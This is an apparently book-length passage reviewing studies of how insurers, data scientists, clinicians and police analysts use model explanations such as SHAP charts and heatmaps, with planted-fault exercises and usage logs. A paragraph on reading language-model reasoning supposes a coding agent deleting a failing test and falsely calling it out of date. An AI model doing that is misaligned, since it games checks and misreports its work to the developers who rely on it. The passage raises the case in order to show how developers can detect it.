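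Investigators can record a session and then review it with the participant. *XNLI* (2023) used this method to study a tool that explains how software has interpreted a plain-language question about data. The researchers noted whether participants ignored the explanation, only viewed it, or viewed it and adjusted the analysis. Participants viewed the explanation about equally often for results they had expected (125 of 149) and results they had not (79 of 95), so opening an explanation is not in itself a sign of doubt. They went on to adjust something 44 per cent of the time for unexpected results and 30 per cent for expected ones.

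### The Swiss insurance company

In their study of the Swiss insurer, Benk and colleagues met 14 employees by video call because of the pandemic. Nine worked on models (six data scientists, two pricing actuaries and a data engineer). The other five were claims staff (four case handlers and a case manager) who used an AI system that classifies claims from typed descriptions of incidents. The researchers interviewed all 14, but before interviewing the claims staff, they watched each of them use the system for about 20 minutes.

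Most of the modellers preferred interpretable models or had to use them, which Benk and colleagues attribute to the requirements of actuarial work. One felt more comfortable with a generalised linear model because they could see how it worked. In its basic form, such a model adds up a separate effect for each input, so it misses effects that depend on a combination of inputs. Suppose being a young driver adds 4 points to a risk score and having a powerful car adds 3, but the two together add 12. The basic model would add only 7. The missing 5 points are an interaction, which the model includes only if a modeller knows to add it. With 50 inputs, there are 1,225 possible pairs to consider.

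Some of the modellers dealt with this by running SHAP on a more accurate but complex model to see which interactions it had learned, then adding those interactions to the simpler model. SHAP can reveal an interaction because, in a model that only adds separate effects, a powerful car gets the same marginal SHAP value whoever drives it. If the value is larger for young drivers, the complex model must include an interaction between car power and driver age.

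Benk and colleagues contrast this practice with the usual purpose of SHAP, which is to validate and debug the model it explains. They recommend that designers support the practice where regulation or business needs call for simple models. Their evidence is the modellers' own account. They did not measure whether the simpler models improved or say how many of the nine worked this way.

The modellers also needed explanations for colleagues who did not build models. One said that these colleagues only want to know whether the result makes sense, not how the model works. Translating the technical material was also difficult, and one participant described it as providing "explanations of the explanations". When the modellers judged a model's output themselves, they also used performance measures and a gut feeling from experience.

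Four of the five claims staff were largely unaware that their system used machine learning and thought it matched keywords. Some changed how they wrote as a result. One put the keyword first and the description after it, and another thought the system became confused "when one writes too much". Others typed as much as they could, because the specialists who took over the claim would need the details. Watching the staff work could have revealed these differences, but not the reasons for them. The false belief could also harm later versions of the model, because the company may train them on these texts.

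The claims staff's tool gave no explanations, so their case concerns the use of the AI itself. The researchers only showed them two pictures of possible explanations, one with highlighted words and one with a counterfactual. All five said they would appreciate explanations, but some said they would not have time for them in every case. One said they would mostly be curious, and another thought explanations would suit new users. The staff were predicting what they would do, so their answers are not evidence of how explanations are used.

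Benk and colleagues warn that highlighting words could strengthen the belief that the system matches keywords. This could happen even if the highlighting accurately reflected the model's reasoning, because a handler who sees "windscreen" highlighted may well take it for a matched keyword and write in keywords even more. The researchers suggest explaining how the work fits together and what colleagues do with a case, instead of how the model works internally. This would probably suit the claims staff, who said they trusted the process more than the AI. One did not trust the AI at all but trusted colleagues to finish the case correctly.

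The study shows that these habits exist at one company. Fourteen people are too few to show how common they are.

### Trying out a prototype

Placing a working prototype with staff can show whether busy people would use an explanation, which pictures can't. Researchers have tried this with police analysts in Germany. Even a short trial may reveal problems that an interview would miss. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test in which 11 participants found the explanations meaningful and useful, but a few others had not noticed them. If the researchers had asked only how useful the explanations were, these people might have given a polite answer without having seen them.

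A trial can also show that an explanation would be more useful at a different time or in a different role. For *Sibyl* (2021), researchers showed draft explanation screens to child-welfare screeners. The screeners thought one would be more useful for reviewing past decisions in supervision, and another might be better for training. A screen of similar past cases worried them because their profession discourages deciding a case by its resemblance to others, and the project kept it out of the decision process. The researchers also asked screeners how much the model's score had affected a decision and which explanations, if any, had helped. Including "if any" makes it easy for screeners to admit they used none.

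People tend to praise a new tool, especially when its makers are present. If praise stays high but use falls after the researchers leave, the praise was not good evidence of how useful the tool is in daily work. A trial should therefore last longer than a few weeks and include a usage log.

### What a usage log can show

A log can cover every case and every user, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In a hypothetical example, an insurer puts the explanation behind a button on the claims screen and logs 1,000 cases. Staff open the explanation in 240 of them, once each.

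| | Cases | Share of all cases | Share of openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened before the decision was recorded | 60 | 6% | 25% |
| Opened after the decision was recorded | 180 | 18% | 75% |
| Never opened | 760 | 76% | – |

The explanation can have informed at most 6 per cent of the decisions, assuming that staff can see it only in the panel and that nobody revises a decision after recording it. Three quarters of the times that staff opened the panel, they had already made the decision, and they seem to have been looking for justification or just curious.

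Timing alone cannot show why a handler opened the explanation panel. A handler who opens it two minutes after recording a decision may want wording for a letter to the customer, may wonder why the model disagreed, or may even be checking for a mistake they intend to correct. Openings before a decision is recorded are ambiguous too, because people often make up their minds well before they record anything. A handler looking for support for a settled view can open the panel at the same moment as one who is still undecided, so the true share of decisions that the explanation informed could be close to zero.

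More detail in the log would narrow this down. If team leaders made most of the late openings, they may have been reviewing other people's work. If the sixty early openings were spread across forty handlers, that would suggest an occasional habit across the office, but if two recent recruits made them all, they were more likely learning the job. The insurer can also look at what people did next. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, studied whether such logs could track how primary care physicians opened and responded to alerts in their electronic inboxes. At the insurer, a customer letter written within minutes of an opening would suggest that the handler wanted to justify the decision, and a changed decision would suggest that they were checking it. To learn about the remaining openings, the insurer could use the panel to ask a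 random sample of users what they were looking for.

Clicks are also weak evidence of understanding. Verheyden and colleagues found that how often people clicked, visited pages or hovered over items for more detail did not predict how well they understood the dashboard. People may hover over an item because they are curious or because they are lost.

*Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025) studied the system in daily hospital use. It measured usage by how often clinicians opened the screen that explains a patient's colour rating, and found no significant difference by patients' sex, race, ethnicity or primary language. This count is a reasonable measure of use of the explanation but a poor one for the whole system, because clinicians can see the colour in their patient list without opening the screen.

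The logs came from a trial in four hospitals, reported in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024). The trial covered 33,024 hospital stays with the system and 27,869 with usual care, and the risk of dying in hospital was 35.6 per cent lower with the system. Hospital units received either both the colour and the explanation or neither, so the trial cannot show how much the explanation contributed.

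A rate calculated from such counts depends on what they are divided by. The system updates its score every hour, so there would be far fewer openings per score than per hospital stay. Clinicians also have little reason to open the explanation for a green score when the patient seems well, so the most informative rate may be the one for patients whose score has just turned yellow or red. Similarly, many of the insurer's 760 unopened cases may have been too simple to need an explanation.

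How often people open explanations in a laboratory study is a poor guide to what an organisation should expect, because participants have set aside time for the study and can usually guess what interests the researchers. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), 24 people using a tutoring program opened explanations for an average of three quarters of the hints they received, though individuals varied a great deal. The *XNLI* participants looked at explanations even more often.

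### Eye tracking and planted faults

When an explanation appears automatically, researchers have no click to record. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), one group saw the first page of an explanation without opening it, so the researchers tracked where people's eyes rested. This group paid about as much attention to the explanations as people in the other group who chose to open them. Researchers have also tracked doctors' eyes as they read explanations.

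Eye tracking can show whether and for how long someone looked at an explanation, which neither a log nor an interview can reliably do. It cannot show what they understood, and a long look may come from interest or confusion. It also needs special equipment, so it is usually limited to a few people who know they are being studied. A rougher alternative is to ask staff, straight after a case, what the explanation showed. If they can't say, they probably did not read it, or read it without taking it in.

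Testing whether people notice a fault requires tasks with a known fault. Verheyden and colleagues built biases by age, gender and language fluency into 10,000 invented candidate records, so they knew which groups the job-matching model put at a disadvantage. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the worst-off group for an attribute of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming an attribute such as gender instead of a group, and 14 were wrong. Performance improved with time spent on the task but not with understanding of the measures. Even after using the dashboard, participants had a median score of 43 per cent on the test of understanding. The dashboard made the worst-scoring groups easy to see, so participants could find a bias without knowing what the numbers meant.

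Those participants were told to look for bias, while people at work seldom know there is a fault to find. Researchers have planted faults for data scientists too. The insurer could copy some closed claims, swap the explanations between half of them and ask handlers to process the whole set as usual. One handler might then see three prior claims given as a reason for a customer who has none. If nobody remarks on this, the handlers are either not reading the panel or reading it without checking it against the file, which can lead to over-reliance. If they query the untouched explanations as often as the swapped ones, they are probably guessing. If everyone catches every swap, the faults may have been too obvious, or handlers may have heard about the test. The insurer should not plant faults in live claims, where they could harm a customer.

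### A use register

A use register lists each use of an explanation, with the user's role, the question they asked and the action they took. It should also state the kind of evidence, because self-reports deserve less weight than observed actions. The register below draws on the Swiss insurance study. It includes entries for claims staff that are not uses of an explanation, because anyone planning to add explanations to the staff's tool would need this information.

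| Role and material | Question asked | Action taken | Evidence | Assessment and next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some modellers, with SHAP on a complex model | Which inputs interact? | Added the interactions to a simpler interpretable model | Own account in interviews | Repurposing, and sound if they test the new model. Compare its accuracy on new data with and without the interactions. |
| Modellers, with explanations for non-experts | Does the result make sense? | Put technical material into plainer language | Own account in interviews | Ask the non-experts what they concluded, and compare it with the scope statement. |
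| Some claims staff, with no explanation | What wording will the system understand? | Put keywords first or wrote less | Observation and interviews | Use of the AI, based on a false belief. Correct the belief before adding highlighted words. |
| Claims staff, with two pictures of possible explanations | Would an explanation be useful? | None | Stated preference | Not evidence of use. Try a working prototype and log when people open it. |

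The false belief about keywords is the most urgent to correct, because it already affects what staff type. The insurer could show them how the system classifies two descriptions of the same incident, one in keywords and one in ordinary sentences.

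## How data scientists use explanations

Among professionals who use explanation tools, data scientists are closest to the users the tools were designed for. They can inspect a model and its data, and the tools should help them find faults in both before anyone relies on the results. Some teams do find faults this way. The company that analysed drivers' faces, for example, discovered that its detector for raised cheeks depended on the mouth. But such successes don't show how many faults data scientists miss, which researchers can measure only by planting faults themselves.

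### Six planted problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly went wrong in their work. The researchers then built those problems into a task for 11 participants from a similar background. Each participant received 1994 US census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, a printed tutorial and charts from one tool. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, whose curve for each input they could read directly.

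| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Education included twice, in words and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary grouping | Weekly working hours put into four broad bands | 3 |
| Change over time | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
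| Too few cases for debugging | A request to improve the model from 20 of its mistakes | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems (the counts in the table give a slightly higher average). On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The average of 2.5 problems found per participant overstates how much the tools helped. The two problems that most participants found hardly required a chart, since anyone can doubt whether a model from 1994 still works. Participants found the four problems in the data itself only a quarter of the time (11 of a possible 44 finds). Even then, the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a find, and they asked about each affected input by name, such as age, a prompt that data scientists don't get at work.

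The missing ages produced a visible spike in predicted income at 38. One participant saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages with a statistical test, found that the result agreed with SHAP and concluded, "All's good!" The test used the same faulty data as the model, so the agreement didn't show that the data were right. Two participants, by contrast, made little use of the tool, one because they couldn't tell how SHAP calculated its values.

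### Scrambled charts

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

People who saw the scrambled charts seem to have felt some doubt about the model but not acted on it. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, no more likely to voice suspicions, and rated the model as no less ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two thirds thought the model was ready, while 18.3 per cent gave it a low rating for deployment and 14.2 per cent were neutral. With only about 50 people for each combination of tool and chart, the survey could have missed small differences. People might also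 be more careful with a real release, because a survey rating has no consequences.

Only 5.6 per cent of the data scientists could accurately describe the score axis on a chart of a single prediction, and 1.9 per cent could do so for a chart of the whole model. About half did not understand the axes at all. They read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP charts. Those with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

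### Ready-made charts and less work

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) proposed bounded rationality as a reason for these results. Under this theory, people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. A clear chart gives them such an answer immediately. The researchers asked whether interactive tools, which let users filter cases and try out changes, would make people think harder.

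They randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and gave them the census task with two of the earlier faults, the missing ages and the duplicated education input. A control group had an ordinary model and had to find or write code for most of the charts it wanted. Two groups had ready-made charts, and two had interactive tools from Microsoft and Google. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

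| Group | Average time (minutes) | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19.7 | 59.2% | 4.2 |
| Additive model charts | 3.9 | 44.2% | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42.4% | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 40.9% | 4.5 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 4.6 | 41.7% | 4.7 |

The interactive tools required more effort than the plain charts without improving the answers. Participants complained of too many colours, switches and clicks.

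All four groups with tools scored close to the 40 per cent expected from guessing, since each question had five possible answers and the researchers counted two as correct. That result also weakens the case that bounded rationality caused the low scores. Kaur and colleagues point out that these groups often chose plausible answers over fully accurate ones, but three of the five options were plausible by design, so guessing would have produced plausible answers 60 per cent of the time. The four groups chose them 55 to 65 per cent of the time. They may have settled for a good-enough reading of the charts, or they may have hurried through the questions for a fixed $25 gift card.

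The comparison with the control group is more reliable, but it doesn't show that people are better off without explanations. Its members could also produce charts, and some did. They also read more documentation and wrote more code. Having to decide what to look at and then do the work seems to have helped them.

Experience did not make people less likely to settle for a plausible answer. Accurate answers tended to come with lower confidence (a correlation of −0.25) and a stronger belief that the data contained errors (0.30), but both correlations were weak. They may partly reflect the control group, which was more accurate and more cautious. A manager therefore can't assume that the least confident analyst is right.

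### Experts and novices

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) studied how 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explored a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Both groups spent about a third of the session on SHAP charts but used them differently. Experts began with the purpose of the data and their own hypotheses, looked at a representative chart, skimmed the rest and often wrote their own code to check a point. Novices moved quickly to the charts and based their account of the data on them.

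Novices then scored 80.9 per cent on a ten-question quiz, against 74.2 per cent for the experts. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to working style rather than ability, because the novices had studied every chart closely and remembered more. The gap is less than one question, and with groups this small it could easily be chance. The quiz tested people on reading model outputs and did not measure whether they would notice a fault.

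Because the novices depended on the charts, remembering one wrongly could mislead them. One recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, and thought that the prediction for a particular passenger fitted this pattern. Women were actually far more likely to survive. When the charts showed signs that the model was fitted too closely to a few unusual passengers, several experts mistakenly blamed SHAP and took this as a reason to use it less. Only two recognised that the charts had revealed a problem in the data or the model.

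The "experts" were all aged 30 or under, so the study may not describe people with decades of practice. Naqvi and colleagues discarded their first round of recruits, found largely through public forums, after discovering that most knew less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. Kaur and colleagues recruited partly through similar forums for their 2024 experiment and relied on people's own ratings of their experience, so some of their participants may not have been practitioners. Random assignment still keeps their comparison between groups fair.

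### How a check becomes a rationalisation

A sanity check goes wrong when the data scientist sees familiar inputs at the top of the chart, thinks of a reason they might matter, and takes that reason as confirmation. The data scientist then stops looking without having tested anything.

It is easy to find reasons why a ranking of inputs makes sense. Someone usually chose the inputs for their relevance, so people can justify almost any order. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, one participant with a scrambled SHAP chart went through a person's education, job, marriage and race and decided that a high income "makes actual sense". Another, with a real chart, accepted that widowed people earn more because they are more likely to inherit assets, and looked no further even though an inheritance isn't earnings.

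A convincing story about a model's chart can be weak evidence that the model is sound. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 models are sound, and that reviewers can think of a convincing story for 95 per cent of the sound models and 85 per cent of the faulty ones. They would find stories for 855 sound models and 85 faulty ones. A model with a convincing story would then have a 91 per cent chance of being sound, compared with 90 per cent before anyone looked at the chart.

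It is easy to make the same mistake with heatmaps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the data it had learned from. It compared these methods to edge detection, which picks out the outlines in a picture without using any model. A map that traces the outline of a bird looks as if it came from a model that recognises birds. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that this may be why heatmaps have done little to help people predict what a model will do.

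Data scientists are less likely to make this mistake if they write down what they expect before opening the chart. Someone who expected income to rise smoothly until late middle age would have had to explain the spike at 38. A survey participant with only two months' experience of machine learning reasoned in roughly this way, worrying that the spike came from one particular group of people, who would not stay 38.

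### Explanations as bug detectors

Most tests of whether explanations help find bugs involve spurious correlations, patterns that help a model on its training data but have no real connection with the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a model that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markers that differed between hospitals. Test data often contain the same pattern, so the model looks accurate until someone uses it elsewhere.

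In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such patterns in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the pictures in one category, trained models on them and confirmed that the models relied on the addition. Heatmaps highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it. The researchers scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. For hand X-rays, the four heatmap methods averaged between 0.65 and 0.81 when the model used the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 when it ignored the tag. For dogs, the ranges were 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model used it. No heatmap method reliably revealed the blurred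 background.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
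|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning, because no group without one clearly rejected the faulty model. That is fair if the explanation has to stop a release. But heatmaps and concept scores did lower the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, which might be enough to make a careful team investigate. The only group to reject the model had both a warning and concept scores, which measure how strongly a prediction depends on something the user has named in advance. However, warnings also lowered the median rating of the sound model from 4 to 3 among people who saw only predictions and among those who saw concept scores.

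The wolf experiment with LIME had a better result, probably because snow is easy to see and obviously not part of a wolf. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal spurious correlations that nobody suspected, and proposes a way to score how well different kinds of explanation do this. A good score would show that the explanation contains the necessary information, but not that a busy data scientist would notice it.

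*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the human reviewer with an algorithm trained to detect a bug. The algorithm succeeded when given only the model's predictions, but when given heatmaps instead, it answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 50 to 65 per cent of the time. People may do better with heatmaps than an algorithm, but the result is a reason to look at a model's mistakes before its explanations. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that people did learn from heatmaps which features an image model was sensitive to, but that this helped them very little in predicting its output for new pictures.

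In the newest results, explanations look more promising for repairing a model's faults than for finding them. Delzer and Bender compared ways of correcting image models that relied on a spurious feature, using small datasets in which very few pictures broke the link between that feature and the correct answer. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent method added altered pictures, generated by a counterfactual tool, to the training data so that the feature no longer predicted the answer.

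Every other method they tested needed labels showing which pictures contained the feature, so someone had to find it first. The researchers tried to automate that search with SpRAy, a tool that groups similar heatmaps so that a person can look for groups that suggest a bad strategy. It worked poorly when the features were complex or when too few pictures broke the pattern. A shortage of such pictures also made it hard to tell which corrected model was best. Explanations are therefore more useful to a team that already suspects a particular fault than to one looking for unknown faults.

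### Choosing inputs, persuading people and ticking boxes

Data scientists also use explanations for purposes other than finding faults. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who knew the tools well. The developers used the tools to debug and improve models, learn about the subject and build colleagues' trust. All ten ranked features by average attribution, although they knew this could mislead. One called ranking a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things" but thought it could at least show whether a model relied on reasonable features.

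An average can hide an input that matters a lot in a few cases. If a rare type of policy moves one claim in 100 by 20 points and has no effect on the rest, its average effect is 0.2 points, so it ranks below an input that moves every claim by one point. Seven developers became less certain that they understood the model when Okeson and colleagues showed them rankings based on other statistics, such as the range between the highest and lowest values. That was probably an improvement, but the developers worried about how long the comparison would take.

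The developers also used rankings to decide which inputs to study in depth. They could easily go on to use rankings to decide which inputs to keep, but the redundant education columns in the 2020 task show why that is risky. Education's importance was split between the two columns, so each looked less important than education really was. Removing one might make no difference, but removing both because of their low ranks could lose useful information. Rankings are a reasonable way to choose which inputs to test, but the test itself involves retraining the model without the input and measuring its accuracy on new data. The Swiss insurer's modellers, who used SHAP to find interactions for a simpler model, would need the same kind of test.

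Data scientists may use explanations more often to persuade people than to debug models. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed ten people in industry and five in universities who worked on explanations for language systems. The researchers classified 13 of the 15 as wanting explanations at least partly to justify a model's outputs, for example to users, clients or regulators. One consultant wanted "to remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". Every interviewee used SHAP, LIME or both, but 11 said their methods were insufficient for their goals.

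Showing clients an explanation is an intended use if it helps them judge the model. It becomes a problem when the data scientist has already decided to deploy the model and picks charts to win approval. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, some participants planned to convince a customer with the same charts and stories that had convinced them, so the customer would have received the data scientist's rationalisation as evidence.

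There is less evidence about explanations produced mainly to satisfy a checklist. Seven of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees said that explainability was a main requirement in their projects, and one cited regulatory compliance as a motive. People in industry also found it hard to work out what new laws such as the EU's AI Act required. A team in that position can easily produce a SHAP chart because it is the best-known kind of explanation. The interviews don't show how often this happens or whether anyone reads the chart afterwards. The researcher who told Bhatt and colleagues that explainability sometimes became a formality described the same risk.

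### Reading explanations written by language models

Developers increasingly get explanations as prose instead of charts, including the reasoning an AI agent writes as it works. Researchers have published little about how developers use this reasoning for debugging. The closest evidence is *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026), which reports interviews with nine researchers and practitioners about checking explanations written by AI models. Those in industry almost always had another model score the explanations, because people could not read them all. One said they usually looked at a sample, "which is not very satisfactory". Several found the scores hard to interpret or verify.

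The researchers then built a tool that shows the distribution of three automatic scores for a model's explanations of its answers about pictures. Users can pick out unusual combinations of scores and see how the tool calculated each one. In a test with 16 people, participants flagged an average of 2.44 possible problems in ten minutes, compared with 1.69 with a spreadsheet-style display of the same information. The advantage is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 1.47), and nobody checked whether the flagged problems were real.

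One example shows why a developer should not rely on a single score. A model described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic, when the right answer was competitive. Its explanation still got full marks for mentioning the relevant objects, the cow and the sheep. The other two scores were low, but one was low partly because the judging model could not use the picture to confirm general knowledge about grazing.

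None of the three scores measures faithfulness. In this study the model chose its answer first and then wrote an explanation for it, so even an accurate description of the picture might be unrelated to the choice. An agent's reasoning comes before its action and may be more informative, but language models often leave out something that changed their answer. A developer can use the reasoning to form a hypothesis and then test it. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and writes that the test was out of date, the developer can check the project's history to see whether it was. They can also rerun the agent from the same point with the test passing. If the agent usually keeps the test then, the failure probably influenced the deletion.

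### Signs that a sanity check is not checking

A manager can look for several warning signs in a team's records and meetings:

- Nobody writes down what they expect before opening the charts.
- The comments on a chart would suit it equally well with the order of the inputs reversed.
- Reviewers can't say what the numbers on the axis measure or what comparison group they use.
- The review covers only the average ranking, never individual mistakes or unusual cases.
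- A second check uses the same data as the first, and the team treats their agreement as independent evidence.
- When a chart looks odd, the team blames the tool and moves on.
- No check has ever delayed a release or changed a model.

None of these is proof, because a team with clean data and good models may go a long time without finding a problem, and an experienced analyst may have clear expectations without writing them down. The way to find out is to give the team a dataset or model with a fault that someone else already knows about, and see whether they find it.

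### A planted-fault exercise

The insurer from the earlier examples could run this exercise on a copy of its claims data. Someone outside the reviewing team takes 10 per cent of the claims that needed specialist review and replaces their amounts with the average for all claims, say £4,200. This imitates the missing ages in the 2020 task. That person then trains one model on the altered copy and another on a clean copy, and keeps both away from live systems.

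Before anyone reviews the models, the organiser has to confirm that the faulty one has learned the fault. Adebayo and colleagues did this by adding the planted signal to pictures that the model had put in other categories, and counting how often it switched to the category linked with the signal. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10 per cent. The insurer can take claims that the model would not send to a specialist, change their amounts to £4,200 and count how many it would now send. The rate may not reach 85 per cent, but it should be far higher than for the clean model. If it isn't, the model has mostly not learned the fault, and reviewers can't reasonably be expected to find it in an explanation.

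Reviewers then receive one of the models, along with the charts, paperwork and deadline they would normally have. They decide whether to release it and give their reasons. They should know that the company runs such exercises, but not which models are part of one or what kind of fault to look for. The results of two hypothetical teams show why the exercise needs a clean model.

| | Held back the faulty model | Held back the clean model | Named the fault |
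|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 12 of 20 reviews | 11 of 20 reviews | 1 |
| Team B | 12 of 20 reviews | 2 of 20 reviews | 10 |

Both teams stopped the faulty model equally often, but Team A is cautious about everything, while Team B can tell the two models apart and usually knows why. A small team will need to repeat the exercise with different faults over several months, because a handful of reviews could easily go well or badly by chance.

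The organiser should also have some reviewers work from the data and code without ready-made charts, like the control group in the 2024 experiment. If they find more faults than the reviewers with charts, the team should examine the data and write down its expectations before opening the charts. If neither group finds the fault, better charts are unlikely to help, and the company should add an automatic check for values that occur too often. A simple count would have revealed the many claims for exactly £4,200.

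## How clinicians, police analysts and other frontline specialists use explanations

Designers of explanation tools mostly want to help frontline specialists decide when to accept a prediction, as in the LIME paper's flu example. Specialists also use explanations to choose what to examine next, find something to fix, back up a view they already hold, train newcomers and answer colleagues' questions, though they often skip the explanations. Most of the evidence comes from small studies, many using prototypes, so it is better evidence that these uses exist than of how common they are.

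### Deciding where to look next

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. They saw a prototype that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate and lists the three factors that contributed most to the prediction. The clinicians saw correct warnings for two patients, each with two such lists calculated by different explanation methods. For the first patient, the vital sign that triggered the alarm was at the top of one list and missing from the other. For the second, both lists included the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

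The disagreement bothered few of the clinicians. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and should be only one consideration among many. Three said that different explanations could lead to the same decision. Their view makes sense if the list is meant to prompt a bedside review, since either list would do that. A factor can be a good place to start looking even if it didn't cause the illness, and checking a poor suggestion may take only a few minutes. Using the list this way is sound as long as the clinician also looks beyond the listed factors.

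However, the scenarios included no false alarms. With a false alarm, two different lists could lead a clinician to look for two different problems that the patient doesn't have. None of the 14 had used an AI-driven tool at work (eleven had used simpler decision aids and three worked with paper charts), so they were all predicting what they would do.

The same weakness affects Rahman's conclusion that clinicians need explanations less as they become familiar with a tool. Eleven participants said their trust would depend on repeated use and accurate predictions, which is plausible. But each gave only one interview of up to an hour, and nobody followed them as they gained experience with a real system.

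### Treating listed factors as things to fix

Ten of Rahman's clinicians wanted explanations to show information they could act on, such as a trend in blood pressure, rather than routine figures such as length of stay. One nurse pointed out that everyone already knows longer stays are riskier. This is a reasonable request from busy people, but if the model relied on length of stay, a list that omits it doesn't fully explain the prediction. Showing only information they can act on may also encourage readers to treat everything on the list as a cause. For example, an infection may cause a fast heart rate that raises the predicted risk, but slowing the heart would not cure the infection.

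Separating signs from causes, as doctors learn to do, is harder in police work. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes a Dutch police station that used the Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where and when burglaries and other common crimes are likely. The station's intelligence officers turned these predictions into advice for police managers. Over 31 months, Waardenburg observed the intelligence officers for 565 hours and conducted 33 interviews with officers, managers and the system's developers.

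One intelligence officer said the reasons for a prediction affected what to recommend. If the system marked an area because of past crimes, the officer could recommend patrols, but if it did so because the residents were wealthy, the police should warn them to improve their locks. Both recommendations treat an input to the model as a cause of crime. Burglars may choose a wealthy area for its wealth or because it is close to a motorway, and the model's weights can't show which. Better locks may still prevent burglaries, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the model.

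Evaluators from the police academy had proposed that the officers look for causal explanations of the predictions, and the lead data scientist wanted somebody who "thinks about the causes of high risk". So in this case the officers were using the system as intended, but that use went beyond what the model could support.

The Dutch officers wanted causes, but their system gave no explanations, so the case doesn't show how they would have used feature attributions. German police analysts who did see attributions also wanted causes. In *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing* (Beer, Mindlin and colleagues, 2025), four analysts tried a tool that explained burglary predictions. One said they would understand an explanation along the lines that people in a poor neighbourhood can't afford watches, so nobody burgles them. The model relied mainly on the number, concentration and timing of past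 offences, so an explanation like this would have misrepresented how it made predictions.

### Replacing the predictions

The Dutch intelligence officers first copied out every prediction for the managers, who found the lists too long and ignored them. The officers then asked the data scientists which variables contributed to each prediction. "Even if it's only a top three, that's already something," one said. The data scientists replied that the calculation was too complex to display and sent a list of all the variables in the model.

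Waardenburg attributes the difficulty to the size of the dataset and the number of predictions. But the system used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and it had only 47 predictive variables. For each area, the data scientists could have multiplied each variable's weight by the difference between its value there and its average, then listed the three largest results. For this kind of model, the multiplication gives the same values as marginal SHAP on the log-odds scale. The order might have been unstable because some variables overlapped, such as the time since the last burglary and the number of burglaries in the past two weeks. The list would not have shown why burglars chose the area, but it would have truthfully answered the question the officers asked.

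Without an explanation for the predictions, the officers looked for reasons in police records. They added details such as student housing, outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them, including burglary predictions for places with no burglary the week before. They cut the average list from 28 time slots and 56 locations to five time slots and two locations. The managers liked the result and invited the officers to their regular meetings.

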